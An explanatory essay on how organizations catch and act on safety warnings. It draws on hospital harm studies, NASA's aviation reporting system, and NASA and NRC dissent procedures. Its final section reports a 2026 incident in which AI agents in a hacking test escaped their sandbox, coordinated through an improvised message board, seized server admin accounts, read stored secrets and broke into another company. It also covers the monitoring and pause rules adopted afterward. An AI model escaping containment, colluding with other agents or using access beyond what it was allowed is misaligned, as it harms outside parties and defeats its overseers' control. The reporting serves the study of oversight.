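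The HHS inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Of the 266 harm events in the sample, hospitals captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The inspector general couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured the other 16%, so the capture rate was between 35% and 51%.

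| Study | Patients discharged | Events | Captured | What counted as capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classen and colleagues | October 2004 | 393 | 4 (1%) | Voluntary reports |
| HHS OIG, 2012 | October 2008 | 293 | 40 (14%) | Incident reporting systems |
| HHS OIG, 2025 | October 2018 | 266 | 94 (35%) or more | Incident reporting or other surveillance |

TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* describes the change from 2012 to 2025 as an improvement in reporting. However, the last column shows that most events captured in the later study came to light through reviews of medical records (54%) or real-time monitoring of patients (40%). Hospitals seem to have become better at finding harm, but the figures don't show that nurses and doctors became more willing to report it. They suggest that a hospital can catch more problems by searching for them than by waiting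 for someone to speak up.

Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, often because they saw them as known complications or side effects. That view is sometimes reasonable, since a hospital may learn nothing new from a known side effect that staff treat at once. Classen and colleagues also did not try to separate preventable events from the rest. A reporting system could therefore capture well under 100% of events and still serve its purpose.

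Another reason an engineering company can't apply these percentages to itself is that the hospitals were counting harm that had already happened. A technical warning is often about harm that hasn't happened yet, and there may be no equivalent of a patient's chart in which to look for it. The hospital figures are still useful for checking optimistic assumptions. In the elevator example, where each step succeeded 80% of the time, 64% of dangers were recognized and reported, compared with 14% of the harm in the 2012 study.

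### What happened to the reports

Hospitals did not investigate every reported event, and they made changes after even fewer. Of the 40 events that staff reported in the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 and changed a policy after five. In the 2025 study, the inspector general had enough information to follow 48 captured events, of which hospitals investigated 17 and made improvements after 11.

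Some of this is sensible, because hospitals chose to investigate the events they thought they could learn most from, and one policy change can prevent many future injuries. But information about a quarter of the events reported in the 2012 study never became available to the staff responsible for patient safety. Federal or state rules also required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to outside authorities, but they reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

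### A neutral receiver for aviation hazards

On December 1, 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn TWA's.

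The FAA decided to collect reports of such near misses from the whole industry. But because the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licenses, it recognized that they would hesitate to admit mistakes to it, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. So it paid NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976.

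The FAA also offers limited immunity. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, provided the violation was also accidental and didn't involve a crime or an accident. In addition, the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. This gives pilots a selfish reason to report, which probably works better than an appeal to duty.

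NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. Two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
2. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever is able to fix it.
3. They choose some reports for fuller analysis and may phone the reporter with questions.
4. They return the part of the form that bears the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing, and destroy the original report.
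5. The anonymous version goes into a database that anyone can search.

Analysts can question the reporter before they erase the name. Staff at an anonymous hotline can usually ask follow-up questions only if the caller checks back. In NAVEX's hotline data, reporters at the median organization checked back on only 31% of anonymous reports, a five-year high.

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and sent over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Through 2023, it sent about one alert for every 280 reports. Some of the hazards were small and easy to fix. In 2023, ASRS alerted Los Angeles International Airport that a painted X on closed pavement was hard to make out, and the airport agreed to enlarge and move it. ASRS also sent an alert that pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, the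 loop a plane flies while it waits, and the FAA promised to correct the charts.

NASA also credits ASRS with helping bring about larger changes, including the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical stages of flight and the system that warns pilots of a possible collision. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. ASRS has no authority to correct problems itself, so an airport, an airline or the FAA must still decide whether to act.

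Most reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) come from people who operate aircraft. In February 2026, pilots sent about 69% of them and mechanics about 3%. Aircraft equipment was the subject of nearly a quarter of its alerts between 2014 and 2023. But a pilot can describe only how a system behaved in flight, so ASRS would usually learn of a design flaw after the plane was in service. An engineer with doubts about an unfinished design needs a different channel.

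### Why the reports can't give an accident rate

An accident or incident rate is the number of events divided by something like the number of flights, so calculating one requires a complete count of events. ASRS receives reports of only some events, and the share reported varies. If it receives 100 reports of pilots lining up with the wrong runway, there may have been 150 such cases or 5,000.

The FAA advises against using Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) reports to estimate trends or how common different problems are. Nobody verifies most of the reports, and even senior pilots misjudge how far a plane dropped in turbulence. Some people have never heard of ASRS. The immunity offered to reporters may also skew the sample, because a pilot who has broken a rule gains more from filing than one who has noticed a confusing sign. The public database is even more selective. An undated InvestigateWest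 article reported that analysts at the time fully processed only about 20% of the reports they received.

Trends in the yearly totals can be misleading. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but this doesn't mean flying became 22 times more dangerous. Reports fell by 39% from 2019 to 2020, almost certainly because the pandemic grounded so many planes. When they passed 100,000 in 2023, NASA called this a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. It may have been, but more air traffic would also produce more reports. Boeing's positive interpretation of its own surge in submissions in 2024 has the same weakness.

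### When better teams report more errors

Amy Edmondson ran into this problem in the study that led to her work on psychological safety, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She surveyed nursing teams in eight hospital units and compared their answers with the number of medication errors on record. She expected well-led teams to make fewer errors, but the teams that rated their leaders and working relationships more highly had more errors on record.

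Edmondson suspected that better-led nursing teams recorded more errors because they were more willing to admit them, since good leadership was unlikely to make nurses careless. A researcher who didn't know the error figures then observed the units and found large differences in how openly people talked about mistakes, which broadly matched the error counts. The study covered only eight units and didn't measure how many errors each team really made. Still, it shows that a hospital that ranked its teams by recorded errors could have punished the wrong ones.

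Here is the same effect in an invented factory, where an inspector somehow knows about every hazard:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 200 | 100 | 150 |
| Share that employees report | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Reports | 40 | 80 | 30 |
| Hazards nobody reports | 160 | 20 | 120 |

In the second year, a new manager thanks people for reports and fixes the hazards they find. Reports double and hazards fall by half. In the third year, her successor blames people for bad news. Hazards rise again, and reports drop to their lowest level. Someone who saw only the report counts would think the third year was the safest and might promote the successor.

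More reports are not always a good sign, because hazards may have increased. If hazards had doubled from 200 to 400 and employees still reported 20% of them, reports would also have gone from 40 to 80. Ten of the 34 hospital administrators interviewed by the inspector general said their data were sometimes hard to interpret. One example is a rise in reports that could mean either more harm or better reporting.

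The count also depends on what a company includes, so changing its record-keeping could double its apparent reporting rate. According to NAVEX, organizations that log conversations with managers, emails and letters along with hotline and web reports had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees in 2025, compared with 1.06 for those that count only hotline and web reports.

### Measures that say more

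Four other measures follow a warning further along its route:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Capture rate | Of the hazards an independent search finds, the share that employees had already reported |
| Time to a decision-maker | Days from the first report until someone who can stop or change the product sees it |
| Share answered | Reports whose sender received a written disposition, out of all reports |
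| Share leading to a change | Reports that led to a change in a product, test or procedure, out of all reports |

A written disposition is a recorded answer that says what was decided, by whom and why.

The capture rate is the hardest to measure. The elevator company could ask engineers from another division to search a random sample of test logs, warranty claims and repair records for anything that might be dangerous. If they found 50 hazards and employees had already reported 15 of them, the estimated capture rate would be 30%, though with a sample this small the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 19% to 44%.

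The company can also use that result to estimate its total number of hazards. If employees reported 60 hazards in the same period and that was 30% of the total, there were about 200. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and counting how many of them appear in the next catch. The method assumes that the reviewers and the employees find hazards independently, but both are more likely to notice the obvious ones, so the estimated capture rate will be too high and the estimated total too low.

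Measuring how long a warning takes to reach a decision-maker requires only the dates it was raised and received, but companies tend to record when cases open and close. The median hotline case in NAVEX's data took 28 days to close, but a clerk can close a case quickly by sending it to the wrong department. In GM's switch case, the first engineering inquiry closed in about four months, and the vice presidents who could order a recall first met about it almost nine years later. A company should also count warnings that have not yet reached anyone with authority, because leaving them out would make its average look better as it lost more warnings.

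When measuring the share of reports answered, it matters whether the reporter received the answer. A company that posts replies to anonymous reporters on a web portal may count all of their reports as answered even if most of the reporters never log in again. A reply can also be wrong, as it was for the Boeing representative who asked about a faulty sensor in 2016. The company could ask a sample of reporters whether the answer dealt with their concern.

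The share of reports that lead to a change is easy to inflate. Some of the improvements hospitals made after harm events were staff training, which is cheap and may alter little. A low share may mean that managers ignore good warnings or that employees report many harmless things. To tell the difference, a company could have engineers who weren't involved in the original decisions reread a random sample of rejected reports, without telling them what was decided. If they think one in 50 deserved action, the company is probably rejecting the right reports. A figure of one in five would mean it has found some hazards that it can still fix.

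## Procedures for technical dissent in spaceflight and nuclear power

NASA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, both have formal dissent procedures. NASA built much of its system after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, while the NRC's dates to the 1980s or earlier.

### Engineers who don't answer to the project

The Columbia investigators recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and all waivers to them. They wanted headquarters to fund it directly and to give it no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA first planned a system of "warrant holders", modeled on a US Navy submarine-safety program. It then moved to an arrangement closer to the one its Goddard center already had, according to Hyde and colleagues.

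Under NASA's technical authority system, the project manager runs the budget and schedule, while selected engineers, safety specialists and medical officers get their authority from the NASA administrator through a separate chain. A manager who wants to skip a required test needs one of them to approve a waiver. But the manager remains responsible for the mission's safety and success, according to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*. Technical authorities are therefore strongest when a written requirement already exists. On the eve of the Challenger launch, no launch rule prohibited flying in such cold.

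After the Columbia accident, NASA also created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose specialists run their own tests and analyses for projects across the agency. NASA says they took on more than 75 assessments and support jobs in one year. The center could help an engineer who has two odd readings but no budget to investigate them.

An employee who can't accept a decision can file a formal dissent. NASA's training slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process* (the procedure's name until 2020), rule out mild preferences such as "The other alternative is better." The dissenter needs a sound argument about something important enough to take to higher management, and must ask NASA to record and resolve the dissent. A technical authority then gets both sides to agree on what the dispute is, and each side sets out the risks as it sees them. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* encourages a written memo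 on the resolution, partly because writing helps clarify the arguments.

### Two officials vote against a launch

In June 2006, NASA was preparing to launch the shuttle Discovery although its engineers considered the foam over 37 metal fittings on the fuel tank dangerous. The largest piece known to have come off weighed about 0.09 pounds, but computer models showed that pieces up to 0.2 pounds could break away and, in the worst case, cause catastrophic damage. Engineers rated such damage "probable" over about 100 flights. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reported that no shuttle had ever flown with a risk that NASA formally classified as unacceptable.

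Engineers from three NASA centers who worked on the propulsion systems had called the risk of launching STS-121 unacceptable before the flight readiness review, according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006). At the review, which ended on June 17, safety chief Bryan O'Connor and chief engineer Chris Scolese both opposed the launch. Their dissent would normally have gone to a higher-level review, but NASA administrator Michael Griffin was in the room, so he heard their case there and formally accepted the risk.

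O'Connor and Scolese recorded their objections on the certificate that senior managers sign to approve a launch. Each crossed out "I concur with proceeding with this mission" and added a note, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. They remained opposed but would not appeal, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could take shelter on the International Space Station.

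In *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*, Griffin publicly argued that a debris strike would not stop the crew from reaching orbit safely. He also wanted to finish the space station before the shuttle retired in 2010, and he accepted that another major accident should end the program. The record therefore shows who took the risk and why. Before Challenger, by contrast, the officials who could have stopped the launch didn't know about the dispute.

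The rescue plan was a weak point in Griffin's case because a second shuttle would have had to launch with the same foam. O'Connor agreed that approving that launch would be a hard decision.

Discovery landed safely that July, but one safe flight is almost no evidence of who was right. If "probable" meant a 50% chance of catastrophe over 100 flights, the risk would be about 0.7% on a single flight and about 11% over the 17 flights NASA still planned. Griffin could reasonably accept that risk for one flight while O'Connor objected, also reasonably, to making it routine.

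The case was also an easy test of the procedure, because the dissenters were NASA's two most senior officials for safety and engineering, and the person with the final say was listening to them.

### What managers and engineers reported about Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule took astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station in June 2024. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move forward to dock. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters. NASA then spent weeks deciding whether the astronauts should return in Starliner. It brought the capsule back empty in September, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

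NASA later investigated the flight, interviewing 66 people from engineers to senior managers, and published its report in February 2026. Some described yelling in meetings, and one described "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in", according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Thiokol's engineers faced the same reversal of the burden of proof before Challenger.

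Managers had given a calmer account in 2024. The Space Review reported at the time that officials responded to rumors of formal dissents by saying there was nothing to dissent from because they had not yet reached a consensus. They later described the decision to bring Starliner back empty as unanimous. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew program, acknowledged "some tension in the room" but would not call the debate heated.

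Both accounts may be accurate, since people can argue bitterly for weeks and then agree. But the managers' remark shows a gap in the procedure. An employee can file a formal dissent only after someone has made a decision, and much of the pressure on Starliner's engineers came before that. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) quotes an interviewee who recalled colleagues saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants."

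According to the same extract, technical authorities were among those who felt that managers undervalued or ignored their views. More data was analyzed before the final decision only after what the investigators called "governance intervention". SpaceQ (2026) reported that the commercial crew program felt overwhelmed by outside input. This complaint is fair if too many people are commenting and nobody knows who decides.

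The system worked better for the return than for the launch. NASA chose the cautious option, and on the way down another thruster failed, leaving no backup for one axis of control. Losing one more would have killed any crew aboard. But NASA had known about thruster trouble before the launch. *Message from Jared Isaacman* (Isaacman, 2026), a letter to staff from the new administrator, lists ten thrusters lost on the 2019 test flight and three that failed in 2022. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without finding out whether the thrusters could withstand the heat.

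NASA's outside safety panel thought the agency should have declared a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" soon after Starliner docked. This would have put the safety office in charge of the investigation, according to Ars Technica's *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. NASA reported that the panel has since recommended making such declarations promptly. Such a rule has an advantage over formal dissent because it brings in independent reviewers without requiring an engineer to challenge a manager.

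NASA eventually placed the Starliner flight in its most serious mishap category. It does not plan to fly astronauts on the capsule again until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

### A final decision on the Artemis II heat shield

National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* notes that the Orion capsule has no backup for its heat shield. The shield came back from the uncrewed Artemis I mission in December 2022 with damage engineers had not expected. After a long investigation, NASA decided to send four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II without changing the shield's material or flying another uncrewed test.

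On January 8, 2026, Jared Isaacman, who had become NASA administrator a few weeks earlier, brought outside experts together with agency engineers and the chair of an independent review team. Two of the guests, former astronauts Charles Camarda and Danny Olivas, knew about heat shields and had criticized NASA's decision-making. Isaacman also let two reporters attend. *Is Orion's heat shield really safe*, an Ars Technica article by one of them, describes this as an effort at transparency.

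Camarda had expected a technical discussion. He wrote in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that Isaacman began by declaring the decision final, and that Camarda would not be allowed to present his position. NASA's managers presented the meeting as a chance to see the tests and analysis behind their decision. A critic can learn a lot from such a briefing, but it is an appeal only if someone is prepared to change the decision.

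NASA officials said mission managers were unanimous in deciding to launch, according to KEYT. After Starliner, unanimity is weaker evidence of real agreement, because people who think objecting is pointless may also vote yes. The vote does suggest that no top official was still formally opposed, as O'Connor and Scolese had been in 2006. Camarda no longer worked for NASA, so he had no right to file a formal dissent.

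The mission's outcome could not settle the argument either. Before the flight, one critic told Scientific American that the mission would probably succeed but that the risk of heat shield failure was still too high to ignore.

### The nuclear regulator's two procedures

Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employees can object to a draft through the non-concurrence process. Once a position is settled, employees and contractors can challenge it by filing a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO).

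A DPO goes to a panel, usually of three people, including one from a list the filer suggests. The panel reports to a senior manager, normally the head of the office concerned, who decides the case. Under NRC (2023), deputies can also decide cases and senior advisers can chair panels. The filer can appeal, usually to the agency's executive director for operations, and can ask the NRC to publish the file.

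A case from 2008 shows how slow the process could be. The filer disputed the NRC's plan for closing a long-running issue about debris blocking emergency cooling water to reactors. The agency accepted the case on October 6, 2008, the day it was filed, and the head of the office appointed a panel on November 4, according to the NRC's list of documents. By July 2009, nine months after the filing, the case was under appeal. The NRC released the papers in June 2010 in response to a freedom-of-information request (NRC, 2010).

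In March 2026, the NRC set much shorter targets, which Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) describes:

| Procedure | Time before the change | Target since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 business days | 11–15 business days |
| Differing Professional Opinion | Goal of 135 business days, which the NRC sometimes missed | 11–21 business days |

Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said the process had been slow and that many of the disputes were "not all that safety significant". Congress had told the NRC to keep delays in proportion to the safety importance of a dissent. Staff who work on a case now do nothing else until they finish it. In two trials of the new non-concurrence process, cases averaged 7.5 business days.

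A case at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona shows why speed can help dissenters. One of the Unit 3 reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The plant's license let the reactor run for ten days with only one, but the owner asked for up to 21 days and then up to 62. Lochbaum (2017) reports in *NRC's Decision Making* that NRC staff filed DPOs against the agency's approval. A panel that started on the first day and met the old 135-day goal would have reported about four months after the 62 days ended. Under the new target, it would have reported while the reactor was still running with one generator.

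Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, summarized the NRC's answer to dissenters in his subtitle, "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong". The NRC can evidently accept many of a dissenter's technical points and still decide against the dissenter.

The new deadlines could also be too tight for difficult questions. In the 2008 case, the NRC took 20 business days just to appoint a panel, almost as long as it now allows for a whole case. The NRC also uses a new screening tool to rank each dissent by safety significance and decide how many resources it gets. This is sensible for minor disputes, but dissenters often believe that the agency has underestimated a danger, and it could repeat that judgment when it screens their dissent.

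### Few filings and uncertain consequences

Each year the NRC makes thousands of decisions, and King said staff use the two procedures about ten times or fewer. Staff may resolve most disagreements informally, as the agency asks them to in its rules, or they may be reluctant to file. POGO found that few dissents at US agencies have publicly led to change, which could discourage staff from filing, though a dissent may improve a decision without anyone announcing it.

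People have worried for decades about what happens to filers. A panel that the NRC appointed in December 1989 surveyed employees and interviewed filers and managers. A later NRC panel interviewed filers and members of the panels that judged their cases. Such interviews can reveal fear or resentment, but they can't establish how filing affects a career, because someone who files may already be on bad terms with a manager, and someone who misses a promotion may wrongly blame the dissent. A better study would compare filers' promotions and performance ratings over several years with those of colleagues who had similar records beforehand. With ten cases a year, the study would need perhaps a decade of data to detect anything but a large effect.

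### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

The NRC's dissent procedures are for its own staff and contractors. Many nuclear plants have an employee concerns program, an office outside line management that takes concerns in confidence, investigates them and reports back. The NRC does not require plants to have one, but in a 1996 policy statement it said it expects a "safety-conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise concerns with managers or the NRC. Its rules also prohibit retaliation.

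In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the reactor's highly pressurized water.

Employees had seen signs of the leak for years. They photographed rust-colored deposits on the lid in 2000, and they repeatedly had to replace air filters clogged with rust particles. They recorded some of this in the plant's ordinary problem reports. But boric acid deposits were familiar, and staff tended to blame them on leaks from joints above the lid. An employee concerns program would have helped only if someone had suspected that the acid was destroying the lid, or had insisted that nobody could rule this out without cleaning off the deposits.

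The NRC had a chance to find the hole sooner. In the fall of 2001, after inspections found cracks in the lids of similar reactors, NRC staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse for inspection by December 31. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant refueled in the spring, and the NRC agreed to February 16. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had made this decision largely to limit the cost to FirstEnergy. In a 2006 agreement with prosecutors, FirstEnergy accepted that its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the condition of the lid.

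NRC staff could have filed a dissent against the February date, but the procedure then took longer than the disputed delay of less than seven weeks. They were also worried about cracks and did not know about the hole. Neither the plant's channels nor the regulator's caught the fault. It was found only because the NRC had pressed the plant to inspect the lid, much as the hospital reviewers found unreported harm by searching records.

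### Delay and ritual

Managers sometimes complain that dissent leads to endless argument, which NASA people call "churn". Hyde and colleagues reply that churn most often arises when a program has accepted a risk, engineers still strongly disagree, and nobody files a formal dissent to force a resolution. They also count as churn cases in which someone delays a decision by threatening to file, or keeps arguing after losing an appeal. If they are right, formal dissent should shorten many disputes. This is plausible, but they were explaining their own agency's procedure and did not measure how much time it saves.

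A procedure can also become a ritual, in which managers listen politely to a dissent when everyone already knows the answer. Outsiders can find this hard to tell from a fair hearing that the dissenter loses. In 2006, Griffin overruled two senior officials, but he had engaged with their argument, and they agreed with him that the crew had a way out. By Camarda's account, he couldn't present an argument at the Artemis II meeting, so the administrator had none to engage with.

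The procedure also can't resolve some disputes. A technical authority can judge whether a test is adequate, but can't decide how much money NASA gets. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former NASA employees sent the interim administrator a "formal dissent" from changes dictated by the White House, Flying magazine reported.

### Which features have evidence behind them

The two agencies' procedures share several features that an engineering company could copy, and the evidence for them varies:

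| Feature | Most relevant evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Expert receiver | Experts understood the Discovery dispute quickly, but Boeing's experts answered a question about MCAS wrongly | Mixed |
| Independence from schedule and budget | Columbia, Boeing and Davis-Besse show the harm when it is missing | Fairly good, from case studies |
| Duty to answer in writing | Employees often stay silent because they expect no response | Mostly reasoning |
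| Right of appeal | The Discovery dispute reached the administrator, who still launched | Mostly reasoning |
| Power to stop work | Federal regulators forced changes at Theranos, but the NRC let Davis-Besse keep running | Necessary but not enough |

Independence has the best support because several organizations with little else in common lacked it. In each case, people who should have checked a decision depended on, or worried too much about, those who would pay for a delay. NASA's safety panel included independence from cost and schedule pressure in its four principles for technical authority, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). The panel also warned that staff losses and uncertain budgets could weaken NASA's oversight. Even independent engineers need time to read the data to check a decision properly.

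The main argument for written answers and appeals is that they make bad decisions harder to hide and easier to challenge. They also cost little. NASA introduced most of these features together, so researchers can't tell from its record which ones helped. A large company could learn more by requiring written answers in half its divisions for a year, then having outside engineers review a sample of decisions from both halves.

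## What happened to warning signs at AI companies in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. OpenAI had given its agents a hacking test but had not told them to attack anyone. They went looking for the answers online.

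People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble several times in the weeks before the incident, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August. OpenAI investigated itself, but it brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings and asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior. Some of the company's admissions are embarrassing, which makes them easier to believe. But the report names no employees and quotes none of their messages, so it is much harder to tell who warned whom than it was at Boeing.

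### From a note to a break-in

The hacking test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran it in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, with some safeguards switched off to show what the model could do. Two models took part in the break-in. An internal research model carried out most of it. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and did not plan to release it, and only a few employees used it.

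The agents had begun cooperating without permission earlier, during training. On May 12 an agent that couldn't get a file left a note on an internal server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the server became an improvised message board. By May 26 some agents had used what they learned there to reach the internet.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
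|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team observed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 4–6 | The server failed, and responders found that an intruder had administrator control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it and told the software's developer about the flaw |
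| July 7 | No new signal | The hacking tests resumed |
| July 8–13 | Nothing, although agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face from July 11 | Nothing |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| July 19–20 | Another security alert | Staff stopped the tests and found that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |

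OpenAI and Hugging Face had been investigating the same break-in separately. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the passwords, and its investigators had come across the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI made its role public the next day.

### Where each signal was lost

The team made its observation in late May, more than six weeks before the attack, while the agents were in training. On-call staff gave their advice about the hacking test a month later, on June 27. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) merges the two events into a summary in which OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run.

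OpenAI doesn't say whether the May team thought the activity was dangerous or whom it told. The warning was most likely not escalated far enough, because in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know the message board existed, although at least one team had seen it in use.

The delay may also have made the model more dangerous, whereas GM's ignition switch did not get weaker while GM's committees discussed it. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels, which probably made them more likely to think of a message board during the tests. The agents that started a new board on July 8 ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was still open.

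On June 27 the signal failed at intake, where the on-call staff received an alert, worked out where the activity came from, and judged that it didn't require them to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so the staff may have taken an alert about hacking as a sign that the test was working. They may also have seen many similar alerts that turned out not to matter. But the staff had also found the message board, and since a hacking test gives separate runs no reason to exchange notes, someone at intake needed to ask why the runs were doing it.

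After the server failed, responders took it offline the same day they discovered the intrusion and blocked the flaws they knew about over the next day. This time, part of the message was lost at escalation. Leaders knew the server was compromised but did not see what the agents' communication meant, and they could not easily ask about something they had not been told. The repairs therefore addressed the server's flaws but not the agents' behavior. When the tests resumed on July 7, agents found another way out and were on the internet just after midnight UTC.

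The decision to restart was a failure, but whoever approved it may have known only the reassuring facts. A manager who believes that someone has found and fixed a software flaw has a fair case for continuing.

When OpenAI sent its inquiry to Hugging Face on July 17, OpenAI staff knew that agents in a hacking test had recently taken over an internal server, but apparently nobody connected this with news of the break-in. Break-ins at companies are common, so the connection was much harder to see then than it is now.

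Even the signal that worked was slow to take effect. The last alert came at 12:03 on July 19. By 14:43, agents had read 956 passwords and other secrets stored on OpenAI's systems. Responders removed the agents' 22 administrator accounts early on July 20.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Constantin's headline goes further and presents the signals as enough to prevent the attack. Sabin (2026) writes more bluntly in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The June 27 advice supports Sabin's account, because staff had investigated the activity and let it continue. Still, stopping that one run would probably not have prevented the attack if similar tests had started again a week later. OpenAI would have had to halt all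 of them until somebody could explain the message board.

### Signals no person saw

Employees could report only what they noticed, and they missed a lot. After the attack, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past runs, including the reasoning that models write out as they work. It found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

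The test results also contained a warning sign. ExploitGym had suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI checked and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that keeps working on an impossible task has more time to look for a way around it. An engineer who had reviewed the unsolved tasks beforehand might have removed some of them, though a task that no model has solved may be hard rather than impossible.

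OpenAI kept finding old incidents. In September it disclosed that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and a review found earlier unauthorized access that nobody had noticed at the time, according to *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. Assuring employees that they could speak freely would not have helped in these cases, because nobody yet knew of anything to report. As in the hospital studies, people found the problems by searching for them.

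### New rules for stopping a test

OpenAI concluded that agents' behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that it can take several specialist teams to assess. GM's engineers had a similar problem classifying a switch defect that annoyed drivers and also affected the airbags. If OpenAI's security staff classify a model's escape as a software flaw, they will fix the software. Alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend, would be more likely to ask why the model was trying to get out.

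The company plans to centralize its response to incidents. It will define which behaviors staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents, which teams must take part in the response, and who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. The new procedure covers employees' observations as well as automated alerts, so a team that saw a message board today should have somewhere to report it and a rule establishing that it matters.

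OpenAI is also expanding its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. They no longer have to prove that a run is dangerous to stop it, the burden Thiokol's engineers faced before the Challenger launch. Under this rule, the June 27 responders would have needed a convincing explanation of the message board to let the run continue.

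The rule will produce needless pauses. Suppose the monitors raise 100 alerts a month, of which two are real, and staff can clear 90 of the 98 harmless ones in half an hour. They will then pause ten runs, eight of them unnecessarily. That is a minor loss if each pause takes up a day of computing, but eight research teams with deadlines will want the staff to be less cautious next time. Staff will find the rule hardest to follow when a pause threatens an important release.

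OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It reached this conclusion after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Someone would also have had to act on the page, and OpenAI's staff had decided to let the run continue after receiving an alert two weeks before the attack.

### Two employees write to executives

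The signals in OpenAI's timeline don't include any written warning from an employee to the company's leaders, but The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported one on September 29. Months before the attack, two employees had emailed top executives because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

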